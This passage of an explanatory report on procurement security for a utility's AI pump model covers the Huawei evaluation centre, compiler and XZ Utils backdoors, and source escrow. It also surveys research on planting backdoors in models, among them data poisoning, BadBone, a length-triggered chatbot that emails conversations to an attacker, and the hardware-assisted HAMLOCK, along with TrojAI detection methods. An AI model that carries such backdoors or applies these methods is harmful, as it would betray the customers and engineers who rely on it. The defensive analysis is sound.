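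The board gave two main reasons in 2018. HCSEC couldn't trace the code it had read to the programs in use, and some products relied on another company's operating system, whose normal support would end before the products were due to retire. In 2019 the board added that Huawei had no credible plan to fix its engineering. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years, but the board called this a proposed budget for activities not yet specified.

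HCSEC's work gave the UK a fairly good understanding of the defects, and even limited assurance would have been impossible without that understanding. The reports can't show whether Huawei's code was worse than its competitors', because no comparable centre published reports on theirs. An operator that bought from another vendor might have had just as many flaws in its equipment and known about fewer of them.

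Huawei (2019) went further than the board did when it announced that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The NCSC's judgement was about the cause of the defects, which it did not believe resulted from Chinese state interference. The reviewers had found several hundred vulnerabilities and issues in one year, and an attacker could have planted another that looked like an ordinary mistake. At that point the reviewers also couldn't match most of the source code to the programs running in British networks. Their findings are good evidence of poor engineering but much weaker evidence that no backdoor existed.

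### What became of the centre

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which also covered HCSEC because it was part of Huawei's British company. The listing delayed some of the centre's testing tools and equipment. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved HCSEC into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

The sanctions also forced Huawei to replace American components in its products, and the NCSC advised ministers that it could no longer be sure of managing the risk. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It later gave its restrictions legal force, as the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* describes.

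The board's June 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve the next one. In June 2024 the government confirmed that the oversight board had closed and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

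The centre may still be operating. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page on a business data site, lists the company as active in Banbury, with accounts up to December 2024. British networks still contain Huawei equipment that needs examining, but the reviewers' findings are no longer public.

### Thompson's compiler

Even if the centre had reached its goal of matching every program to source code that a reviewer had read and found harmless, those programs could still have had backdoors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

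The attack depends on the fact that a compiler is also a program, and that programmers usually build each new version of a compiler with the previous one. It has three stages:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it builds the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler builds a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.
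3. The attacker builds this compiler, then deletes both changes from its source code.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean. But the infected compiler still produces another infected copy when used to build the compiler, and inserts the backdoor when used to build the password program. Thompson had tried this, and the programmer Russ Cox published Thompson's code in 2023.

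A binary equivalence test can miss a backdoor inserted by an infected compiler. If the reviewers build the product with the same infected compiler as the vendor, both builds will contain the backdoor and will match. HCSEC had to use Huawei's own build tools for the comparison to work.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a defence in the 2000s. The inspector builds the source code of the vendor's compiler with a second, unrelated compiler. The inspector then uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares this final compiler with the vendor's. If the vendor's compiler matches its source and the builds are repeatable, the two should be identical. A difference could mean that the vendor's compiler contains something that isn't in its source. An attacker could defeat the test only by infecting both compilers in the same way.

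Thompson's full attack is difficult and seems to be very rare, but simpler attacks on programming tools do happen. In 2015 some Chinese developers unknowingly used an altered copy of Apple's tools, which added malicious code to the iPhone apps they built even though their own source code was clean.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years, and its overworked maintainer had come to share control. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

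The project kept its source code in a public repository. Like many projects, it also published each release as a separate archive, and the companies and volunteers who assemble Linux systems built the program from those archives. The ones for these two releases contained a build script that differed from anything in the repository. The script extracted code hidden in files that looked like damaged test data and added it to the finished library, but only under certain conditions, such as when someone was building a package for particular kinds of Linux.

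On some systems, the program that handles remote logins also loaded this library. The backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on those computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He announced it on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the main stable versions of Linux.

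A reviewer who read only the public repository would have missed the build script. The test files were there, but they looked like random data, as compressed files normally do. Building the program from the repository and comparing it with the distributed version would have revealed a difference, but building it from the release archive would have produced a perfect match, because that archive already contained the whole attack.

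It therefore matters which source code an inspector receives. If the pump vendor sends the utility a source code archive, the inspector should ask for the full development history and account for any file that is in the archive but not in that history. The inspector should also treat build scripts and test files as part of the program, although they are tedious to read and easy to skip.

### How source escrow works

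The pump utility can't set up its own version of HCSEC. In 2019 the centre's 39 or so staff completed 42 product evaluations, about one per person, even with good tools and years of experience with the same supplier. Source escrow is a more realistic option for the utility.

The vendor, the customer and an escrow agent sign the agreement. The vendor deposits the material, the agent stores it, and the customer is the beneficiary. A useful deposit contains the source code, the build instructions, a list of the tools and outside libraries the build needs, and enough documentation for someone new to the product to take over its maintenance. The vendor should update the deposit with every release, or the customer may receive source code for a version it no longer uses.

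The agent releases the deposit only under conditions in the contract, usually that the vendor has become insolvent, stopped supporting the product, or seriously broken its promise to maintain it. The customer tells the agent that a condition has been met, and the agent notifies the vendor, which has a fixed period to object. If the vendor objects, the dispute goes to an arbitrator or a court. After a release, the customer can normally use the code only to keep its own copy of the product working.

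An escrow agent can check a deposit at several levels. The names differ between companies, but the levels are roughly these:

1. **Inventory.** The agent confirms that the files open, contain no known viruses and match the vendor's list.
2. **Completeness review.** A technician checks whether the deposit seems to include everything needed for a build.
3. **Test build.** The technician builds the program, ideally on a clean computer and without the vendor's help.
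4. **Comparison.** The technician runs the new build and compares it with the version the customer uses.

The first level is much cheaper than the others but proves very little, since a folder can match its list and still lack a library the program needs. Huawei's early deliveries to HCSEC might well have passed an inventory, and the problem became obvious only when somebody tried to build the product.

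Escrow exists mainly for continuity. If the pump vendor goes bankrupt, the utility can hire another company to maintain the software from the deposited source code. Under an ordinary agreement, the deposit stays sealed while the vendor is solvent, so nobody can check it for a backdoor, and the utility is no more secure when it installs the model than it would be without escrow.

### Contract terms that would allow inspection

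To use escrow for inspection, the utility would have to negotiate some extra terms:

- An independent laboratory may examine the deposit before the utility accepts each release, while the vendor is still in business.
- The vendor deposits the complete build environment, including the compiler, and the laboratory builds the installer and runtime from it.
- The laboratory compares its results with the files on the delivered drive, and the vendor has to explain any differences.
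- The vendor fixes serious flaws by an agreed date, and the laboratory checks the repairs.
- The laboratory can tell the utility what it found, even if it can't show the utility the code.

The last point will probably be the hardest to negotiate, because the vendor will worry about its secrets. The Huawei arrangement offers a reasonable compromise, in which the code stayed in a building the company had approved and its customers received the findings.

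Several utilities could also share the cost of one laboratory, as the British operators in effect shared HCSEC. But this works only if they all run the same version. In 2019 HCSEC had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, which duplicated much of the work. The pump utilities should therefore ask the vendor to supply them all with the same release.

### What an AI deposit needs

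An ordinary deposit would cover the pump product's installer and runtime, but the vendor would have to add several other things to cover how it made the model.

| Item in the deposit | What it allows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime source code and build tools | Rebuild the runtime and compare it with the delivered one | What the model has learned |
| Final weights | Confirm that the drive holds the same weights, and keep using the model if the vendor fails | Why the weights have those values |
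| Training code and settings | See how the vendor trained the model, and train another | Whether the vendor really used them for this model |
| Training data, or detailed records of it | Look for poisoned or mislabelled examples | Subtle poisoning that looks like normal data |
| Logs and saved copies of the weights from during training | Check parts of the training run | Tampering before the first saved copy |
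| Test data and results | Repeat the vendor's tests | Behaviour that nobody tested |

If the vendor started from somebody else's model, the deposit should also include that model's weights and a record of where they came from. Otherwise, the inspector would see only the last part of the training.

With the weights and runtime, the utility could keep using the product if the vendor went bankrupt. To correct a fault, such as poor performance in hot weather, it would also need the training code and preferably the data. To inspect the product, it would need all of these and the records of the original training run.

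The data is likely to cause the most trouble, because giving a copy to an escrow agent might break the vendor's promise of confidentiality to the utilities that supplied it. The vendor could instead deposit a description and hash of each dataset and keep the data. In a later dispute, an auditor could ask to see the data and use the hash to confirm that the vendor hadn't altered it. But this wouldn't help if the vendor had gone out of business and deleted its files.

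### Why retraining gives different weights

Even with a complete deposit and an honest vendor, an inspector who trained the model again would almost certainly get different weights. The inspector therefore probably couldn't check the model as they would the runtime, by reproducing it and comparing the result with what was delivered.

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each small batch of examples, which the computer takes in random order. The inspector can reproduce these random choices by using the same seed, the number that determines them. The arithmetic is harder to reproduce because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. In the most common format for precise calculations, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits a large sum among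 thousands of small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The resulting differences in the weights affect later calculations, and after many thousands of steps, two runs with the same seed can produce models with very different weights.

Different chips or software versions can have the same effect. PyTorch has settings that force calculations to happen in a fixed order, which usually makes them slower, but its developers don't guarantee identical results across different versions or types of computer. Repeating a large model's training would also cost about as much as training it the first time.

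Suppose the inspector retrains the pump model anyway, and both versions detect 96 out of 100 known faults. This suggests that the vendor's account of its training is roughly accurate, but it's weak evidence about whether the vendor's model has a backdoor. If somebody poisoned the training data, the retrained model will probably learn the same backdoor, much as a clean program picks up Thompson's backdoor from an infected compiler. If somebody altered the vendor's weights after training, the retrained model won't have the backdoor, but the two will still perform equally well until an engineer happens to test the trigger.

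Binary equivalence is therefore realistic for the runtime but usually not for the weights. The inspector can at least check parts of the training. If the vendor saved the weights every hour, the inspector could start from one saved copy, repeat an hour of training and see whether the result was close to the next copy. This might reveal that the vendor had used different data or swapped in another model. But the inspector would have to allow for small rounding differences, and a careful attacker might hide a change among them.

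A small model's training is easier to repeat exactly. The pump model might train on one computer in a few hours, so the vendor could fix the seed, use the slower deterministic settings and deposit the whole software environment. The inspector could then repeat the run on the same type of computer and expect identical weights. Matching weights would rule out tampering after training, but the inspector still wouldn't know what the model had learned from the data.

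### Escrow services for AI

Some escrow companies now market their services to buyers of AI products, offering to store weights, training data and settings as well as source code. They mostly present this as protection against an AI supplier going out of business, which is a sensible concern with a young company. However, the escrow companies' marketing isn't evidence that a deposit will reveal a backdoor.

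The utility should ask an escrow company what it means by a "verified" AI deposit. It may mean only that the files are present, or that a technician loaded the model and got some predictions. A more useful service would rebuild the runtime, compare the deposited weights with those on the utility's drive, and repeat the vendor's tests. Comparing the weights requires only a hash, so it should cost very little, and it would at least show whether the right model is in escrow before a bankruptcy makes the utility depend on it.

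## Experiments that planted hidden behaviour in AI models

A vendor could deposit everything in escrow and still deliver a model with a backdoor, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it has learned. Researchers have planted backdoors themselves to find out how an attacker might do it and whether a customer would notice. Much of this work goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a certain sticker. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), led by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, found that planted behaviour can survive later training meant to make a model safe.

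### How few documents it takes

An attacker who can't get into a vendor's computers may still be able to influence what its model learns, because large language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from websites that strangers can edit. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a big model.

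In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether poisoned training text could plant hidden behaviour in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

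The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained a version of Meta's Llama to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

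Writing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that real products go through. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Subtler sabotage might also need more examples.

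A model with a backdoor would probably pass a customer's ordinary acceptance tests, because the fine-tuned models with backdoors did about as well on standard tests as those without. It would also pass hash and signature checks.

The pump model learns from sensor records, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to it. But someone at one of the utilities or contractors that supply those records could alter a batch, and the vendor might not know.

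### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that shows how to change a few digits of any application, such as the pennies in the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals to borrowers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and describe two methods that would keep the bank from finding out, each in a different way.

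One method builds a digital signature check into the model. The model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the decision. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, so the bank could run tests for centuries without finding one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The bank would have a better chance of finding the backdoor by looking inside the model, because this method doesn't hide the signature check.

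The other method does hide the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that calculates

decision = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + ...],

where x is the application. The training program picks the g and b values at random and then learns the w values from data. A positive total means approve and a negative total means refuse.

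The attacker runs this program as written, except that the g values aren't quite random. They have a hidden pattern, so adding a secret set of small changes to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each term, so 0.8 becomes about −0.8. The total changes sign too, so −0.9 becomes about 0.9 and the refusal becomes an approval.

To tell these g values from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is too hard for any realistic computer, and they base some of the newest encryption on it. The signature method needs only the weaker assumption that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If either assumption is false, the proof that relies on it fails.

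Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they prove about inspecting weights. That proof covers small networks with a single hidden layer, whereas most modern models have many layers and go through much more training after the random start. It is not known whether the hidden pattern would survive that training. The second method also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one doctored application next to the original can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

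They also suggest some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the vendor used them, though producing the proof takes far more computing than the training. Or the customer could add random noise to each input several times and average the results. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, and too much noise would spoil the predictions. The pump engineers could fairly easily try adding a little noise to their sensor readings, but a vendor who expected this could plan a bigger change to the input.

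*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on its training examples can't get this kind of protection. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker can't plant a trigger that is too complicated for this defender to learn.

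Kaneko tested this on four language models with two triggers that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with a simple key, and both failed with a key designed to be as hard to recover as a cryptographic one. This result doesn't cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the attacker plants those through the random numbers or by editing the model directly. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a utility that has just received a package from its vendor doesn't have.

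### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for the customer

Customers often adapt a general model to their own task. Visual prompt learning does this for image models with little computation. The customer leaves the weights unchanged and computes a border of coloured pixels that steers the model towards the new task when added to every picture. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays inactive until the customer has adapted the model this way.

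The attacker is the vendor, who has to anticipate what the customer will do. The vendor first works out a border as the customer would, then keeps it fixed while retraining the model to misclassify any bordered picture that also has a small white square in the corner. Two rounds of these two steps were enough, and took about 11.5 hours on a single graphics chip.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues adapted clean and backdoored versions of ResNet50, a widely used model, to sort pictures of animals and vehicles. After adaptation, a white square made the backdoored model choose the attacker's category 98.7% of the time, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Before adaptation, the square had no more effect on the backdoored models than on clean ones.

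The backdoored ResNet50 was slightly less accurate than the clean one on the original task, at 72% against 76%. After adaptation to a new task, it was much more accurate, at 91% against 52%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer who compared the two models on the new task would probably have bought the backdoored one.

The delivered model would pass an acceptance test, even if the testers guessed the trigger. The adapted model would also pass unless a test picture happened to contain the square. Waiting until after adaptation to scan would not have solved the problem. Yang and colleagues ran three detection tools on models they had already adapted. Two of the tools cleared all six backdoored models, and the third strongly flagged only the two based on a design called BiT. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize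 the model* wrongly gives the impression that scanners failed because they examined the model before adaptation.

The researchers also tried three ways to repair the models. Only one removed the backdoor, and it cut the adapted model's accuracy from 78% to 52%.

The attacker needs a rough idea of the customer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different but similar set of pictures, the trigger worked 97.6% of the time. When they used photographs of faces, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model performed its task so poorly that any customer would have noticed. The customer also has to follow the vendor's instructions for matching the model's old categories to the new ones. Customers who adapt a model by changing its weights might disturb the backdoor. All the experiments used image classifiers.

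The pump vendor would easily meet the first condition, since it has to ask which pumps a utility runs. If the engineers adjust the model to their own pumps after delivery, they should repeat their acceptance tests. The tests would catch a bad adjustment, though probably not a backdoor.

### MetaBackdoor: the length of the input as a trigger

Most triggers are something in the input, such as a phrase or a white square. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used only the input's length as the trigger. A language model receives information about each token's position because it needs word order to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It can therefore learn to behave differently once a text reaches a certain length, whatever the text is about.

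Researchers from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft added mislabelled examples of a chosen length to the fine-tuning data. Ninety examples made the attack work 91% of the time on average. With more examples, it worked at least 96% of the time on all four models they tested, and accuracy on other texts hardly changed.

The researchers also checked that the models were responding to position. They gave one model short texts, well below the trigger length, and changed only the position numbers so that the words seemed further apart. With normal spacing, the model chose the attacker's answer for 24% of the texts, because it was sometimes the right answer. Doubling the spacing raised this share to 82%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

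A trigger like this can go off by accident. In another experiment, the team trained a chatbot to email the user's conversation to an attacker once the conversation got long enough. They then simulated a user who had never heard of the backdoor:

| Length of conversation | Trials | Trials in which the chatbot tried to send the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
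| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The team calls this a proof of concept because the email goes out only if other software carries out the chatbot's request. An air gap would stop the email from leaving the site.

Anyone who tested this chatbot with short questions would almost certainly pass it. Filters that look for suspicious words wouldn't help much, because there are none. Wen and colleagues tried a filter that deletes unusual words, and at its strictest setting the attack still worked on 90.5% of inputs. Even that small improvement came mostly from shortening the texts. A scanner that searches for suspicious outputs found nothing. A third tool, which mixes extra text into each input, detected the backdoor only when the extra text happened to push the input past the trigger length.

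Further training gave partial protection. Retraining a backdoored model on an unrelated task reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. Training on clean examples of the trigger length also weakened a backdoor that activated at one exact length, but had little effect on one that activated at any length above a threshold.

Wen and colleagues say that testers could find this kind of backdoor if they knew to look for it. Testers would give the model similar inputs of many different lengths and watch for a sudden change in its behaviour. This takes little enough effort that the utility could do it with any chatbot it buys, such as one that answers questions about maintenance manuals. It would be less useful for the pump model if that model always reads the same number of sensor values. The test would also miss triggers based on something other than length.

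### HAMLOCK: half in the model and half in the chip

Some vendors deliver a complete appliance, with the model already running on a specialised chip. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, designed a backdoor for this situation that needs both the model and the chip to work:

1. The attacker changes the weights so that between one and three of the model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations, give an unusually high value when the trigger appears. The model still gives the right answer.
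2. A tiny circuit on the chip monitors those neurons. In the simplest version it reads a single bit.
3. When the circuit detects the high values, a second circuit adds a large number to the score for the attacker's chosen answer, which then wins.

The researchers tested the attack on four sets of images, using a small red or white square or a similar pattern as the trigger. These are some results for the version that alters one neuron:

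| Images | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of the altered model | Attack success on ordinary hardware | Attack success with the altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Road signs | 94.7% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Small photographs | 92.9% | 91.2% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Larger photographs | 71.6% | 69.0% | 0.1% | 100% |

The version that uses three neurons succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time.

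A team that copied the weights to its own computer would pass this model, even if the team knew the trigger and tested it, because the model never misbehaves on ordinary hardware. For the same reason, two tools for detecting backdoored models missed it every time. Tests on the whole appliance would include the chip, but two tools for detecting suspicious inputs did little better than guessing in that setting.

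An attacker could also add a counter to the chip so that the backdoor activated only after months of use. The appliance would then pass an acceptance test even if the test included the right trigger.

The evidence for the hardware half is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed the circuits in standard chip-design software but didn't manufacture a chip. The software estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power use. They argue that existing hardware tests would miss these differences, but they didn't run any of those tests. An attacker would need access to both the model and the chip's design or manufacture. The study covers only custom chips for small devices, not the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and data centres.

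In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia says an effective defence could combine inspecting the finished chip with monitoring the model while it runs. The utility couldn't inspect a chip itself, but it could buy the pump model as files and run them on an ordinary server from another supplier, which would remove the hardware this attack needs. If the vendor offers only a sealed box, the engineers could ask for a copy of the weights and run the same readings through the box and the copy. Any large difference would need an explanation, but the two would agree until a reading contained the trigger.

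Scripps News reports that the security company Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia system while the model was running. The attack needed access to certain parts of the network, and some protections had to be off. A hash check of the weights file would not detect the change, because the attack alters only the copy in memory.

### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

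Researchers planted all these backdoors and chose the models, triggers and tests. They often gave the attacker useful details, such as the customer's task or the chip's design. The attacks' success rates therefore show what a capable attacker could do in good conditions, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely a particular product is to have a backdoor.

None of these studies documents a deliberate backdoor in a commercial vendor's closed model. Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems.

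Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, similarly says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most incidents still involve developers' everyday tools and public collections of code, while manipulated weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. This is one executive's impression, and Zentera sells protection for company networks, but attackers would plausibly prefer easier methods. In one current campaign, attackers look for software package names that AI coding tools have made up, publish malware under those names, and wait for somebody to install it.

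The lack of known cases is more reassuring if people are likely to find backdoors. Suppose ten closed models on the market each have one. If each backdoor had a 50% chance of being found and reported, the chance that all ten would stay secret would be about 0.1%. If each had only a 5% chance, it would be about 60%.

The lower figure is probably more realistic. Outsiders can't examine most closed models, and the tools for detecting backdoors missed most of the ones in these experiments. When a backdoor activates, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. A customer that finds one may keep quiet, particularly if it runs the model on a classified network. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that vendors' models don't often have crude backdoors that activate all the time, but very little evidence against a rare backdoor aimed at one customer.

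The pump utility can make discovery a little more likely by saving the sensor readings from before every failure the model misses. Most of these misses will have innocent causes. But if somebody poisoned the training labels, Kaneko's result suggests that investigators could reconstruct the trigger from enough examples. They might need as many as the attacker used. A single utility may have only a few pump failures a year, so the vendor's customers could usefully pool their records.

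## Searching delivered weights for backdoors with TrojAI's methods and Microsoft's scanner

A customer who has a finished model but none of its training data can still search the weights for signs of a backdoor. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began paying teams to develop search methods in a programme called TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence). Researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models in February 2026. These tools have found many planted backdoors in tests, but they all need access to the weights, and none can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

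### Why TrojAI concentrated on finished models

For TrojAI, IARPA assumed that someone else would train the models. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get models from vendors or public websites and can see little or none of the training data, so a useful check has to work on the model alone. The programme mostly did not cover methods that search the data for poisoned examples.

At first the teams only had to detect backdoors. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing them, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

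### How the blind tests worked

NIST ran the tests. It built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks such as recognising road signs, detecting malware and answering questions. In most rounds, it divided the models into three sets. The research teams used one set, labelled to show which models had backdoors, to develop their detectors. NIST kept the other two sets hidden.

A team uploaded its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran the package on its own computers, without internet access, and sent back a score. The researchers therefore couldn't examine the hidden models by hand, and the detector had to work without their help, as it would for a customer.

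Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could raise their scores by trial and error without building a better detector. This is a form of overfitting, in which a detector fits the quirks of one collection of models and does worse on others. NIST checked for this with the second hidden set and by comparing each detector's results on the public and hidden models. In later rounds, it gave teams fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one poisoned one, to encourage detectors that work on a wider range of models.

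This only partly succeeded. Detectors that did well on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to adapt their methods extensively for each new field. No round involved machinery sensors, so the utility couldn't just download a TrojAI detector and trust its results on the pump model.

### What the scores mean

The main measure of accuracy was AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5.

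Suppose a detector gives two poisoned models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The poisoned model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.75.

A customer with only one model to check also needs a cutoff score for rejecting it, and AUC doesn't provide one. In this example, a cutoff of 0.5 would reject one clean model and accept one poisoned model.

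TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. The programme switched to AUC so that teams could concentrate on telling backdoored models from clean ones.

### Weight analysis

Training a model to respond to a trigger changes some of its weights. Each change may be tiny, but together they can leave a statistical pattern. A team from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, looked for such patterns as follows:

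1. The detector calculates summary figures for each layer of a model, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights vary.
2. It does the same for a collection of similar models that somebody has already labelled as clean or poisoned.
3. A standard machine-learning program learns which combinations of figures distinguish the two groups.
4. The detector calculates the figures for the suspect model, and the program estimates the probability that it has a backdoor.

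These figures don't depend on the order of the weights. An attacker can rearrange the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model does, so a detector that relied on their positions would be easy to evade.

The method is usually fast because nobody has to run the suspect model. These were ICSI's results in seven rounds:

| Round | What the models did | AUC | Time to check all the models |
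|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Detected malware | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Located objects in pictures | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Chose actions in a simulated world | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Processed language | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Chose actions in a simulated world | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Detected malware | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Detected malware | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

Three of the rounds involved malware detection, and ICSI's detector had a much lower AUC in round 18 than in the other two. It still ranked the models better than chance in that round, but its probabilities were misleading. Its cross-entropy was 0.97, where lower is better, while assigning a probability of 50% to every model would have scored 0.69.

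In round 13, a simpler method that fed selected weights directly into a basic classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing, while the best rival method scored 0.93. The simpler method had nearly perfect scores in round 14, so a customer who knew only that result would have badly overestimated the method.

ICSI's detector was also less accurate on larger models, even with the same data and type of trigger. A small model has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change individual weights more than it would in a large model, where the attacker can spread the same effect over many more weights. Reese and colleagues caution that size wasn't the only difference, because larger models also produce more summary figures, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

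A compact pump model that needed most of its capacity for a difficult task would be a fairly good candidate for weight analysis. The utility would struggle with the second step because it has no collection of labelled pump models, whereas TrojAI supplied 238 example models in round 14 and 120 in round 15. A specialist could train a hundred small models on the utility's own pump records and plant backdoors in half of them, but the resulting detector would be reliable only if those models were similar to the vendor's.

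The search is easier if the vendor adapted a public model, because the specialist can subtract the original weights from the delivered ones and examine only the differences. NIST found this made detection so much easier that it trained its test models from scratch whenever it could. This is another reason to ask the vendor to name the exact base model in the bill of materials.

### Trigger inversion

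Trigger inversion starts from a bad result and works backwards to an input that would cause it. An early method for image models, *Neural Cleanse*, searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer. For a model that recognises road signs, the search works roughly like this:

1. The program picks a target answer, such as "speed limit".
2. It adds a random patch to many ordinary pictures and measures how far the model is from choosing that answer for all of them.
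3. It uses the weights to calculate which changes to the patch would bring the model closer to the target, and makes those changes.
4. It repeats this many times, while also trying to keep the patch small.
5. It does the same for every other possible answer and compares the patches.

In the third and fourth steps, the program tries to minimise

distance from the target answer + λ × size of the patch,

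where λ is a number that determines how strongly the program prefers a small patch. Almost any model will call a stop sign a speed-limit sign if the patch covers most of the picture. But if nearly every answer needs a large patch and one needs only a few pixels in a corner, somebody may have trained the model to respond to those pixels.

Reese and colleagues say this was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. It takes much more computation than weight analysis because it has to run the model repeatedly. But it can give investigators a suspected trigger to test themselves, which is better evidence than an unusual average in one layer's weights.

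The pump model would be hard to check if it has only two answers, "healthy" and "failing", because there would be too few patches to compare. A specialist would have to decide how small a change in the readings was suspicious, and need an engineer's help to rule out changes that really indicate a healthier pump.

Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in text than in pictures. A program can darken a pixel slightly and check whether that brings it closer to a trigger, but it can't change a word slightly in the same way. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 30 trillion possible three-token triggers. A trigger could also be an idea or a feature of the conversation, with no fixed wording.

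For these reasons, Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for large language models. Such models made up only 194 of the 19,264 in TrojAI's tests, about 1%, and had at most 9 billion weights. GitLab's offline model has 24 billion, so some models that customers already install behind an air gap are much larger than the language models TrojAI tested.

### False alarms, natural flaws and combined detectors

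False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reported a backdoor when the model was bad at recognising something. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model even if it has no backdoor, could also mislead them. NIST tried to reduce the confusion by making its test models accurate and hard to fool, but a real vendor may not have done the same.

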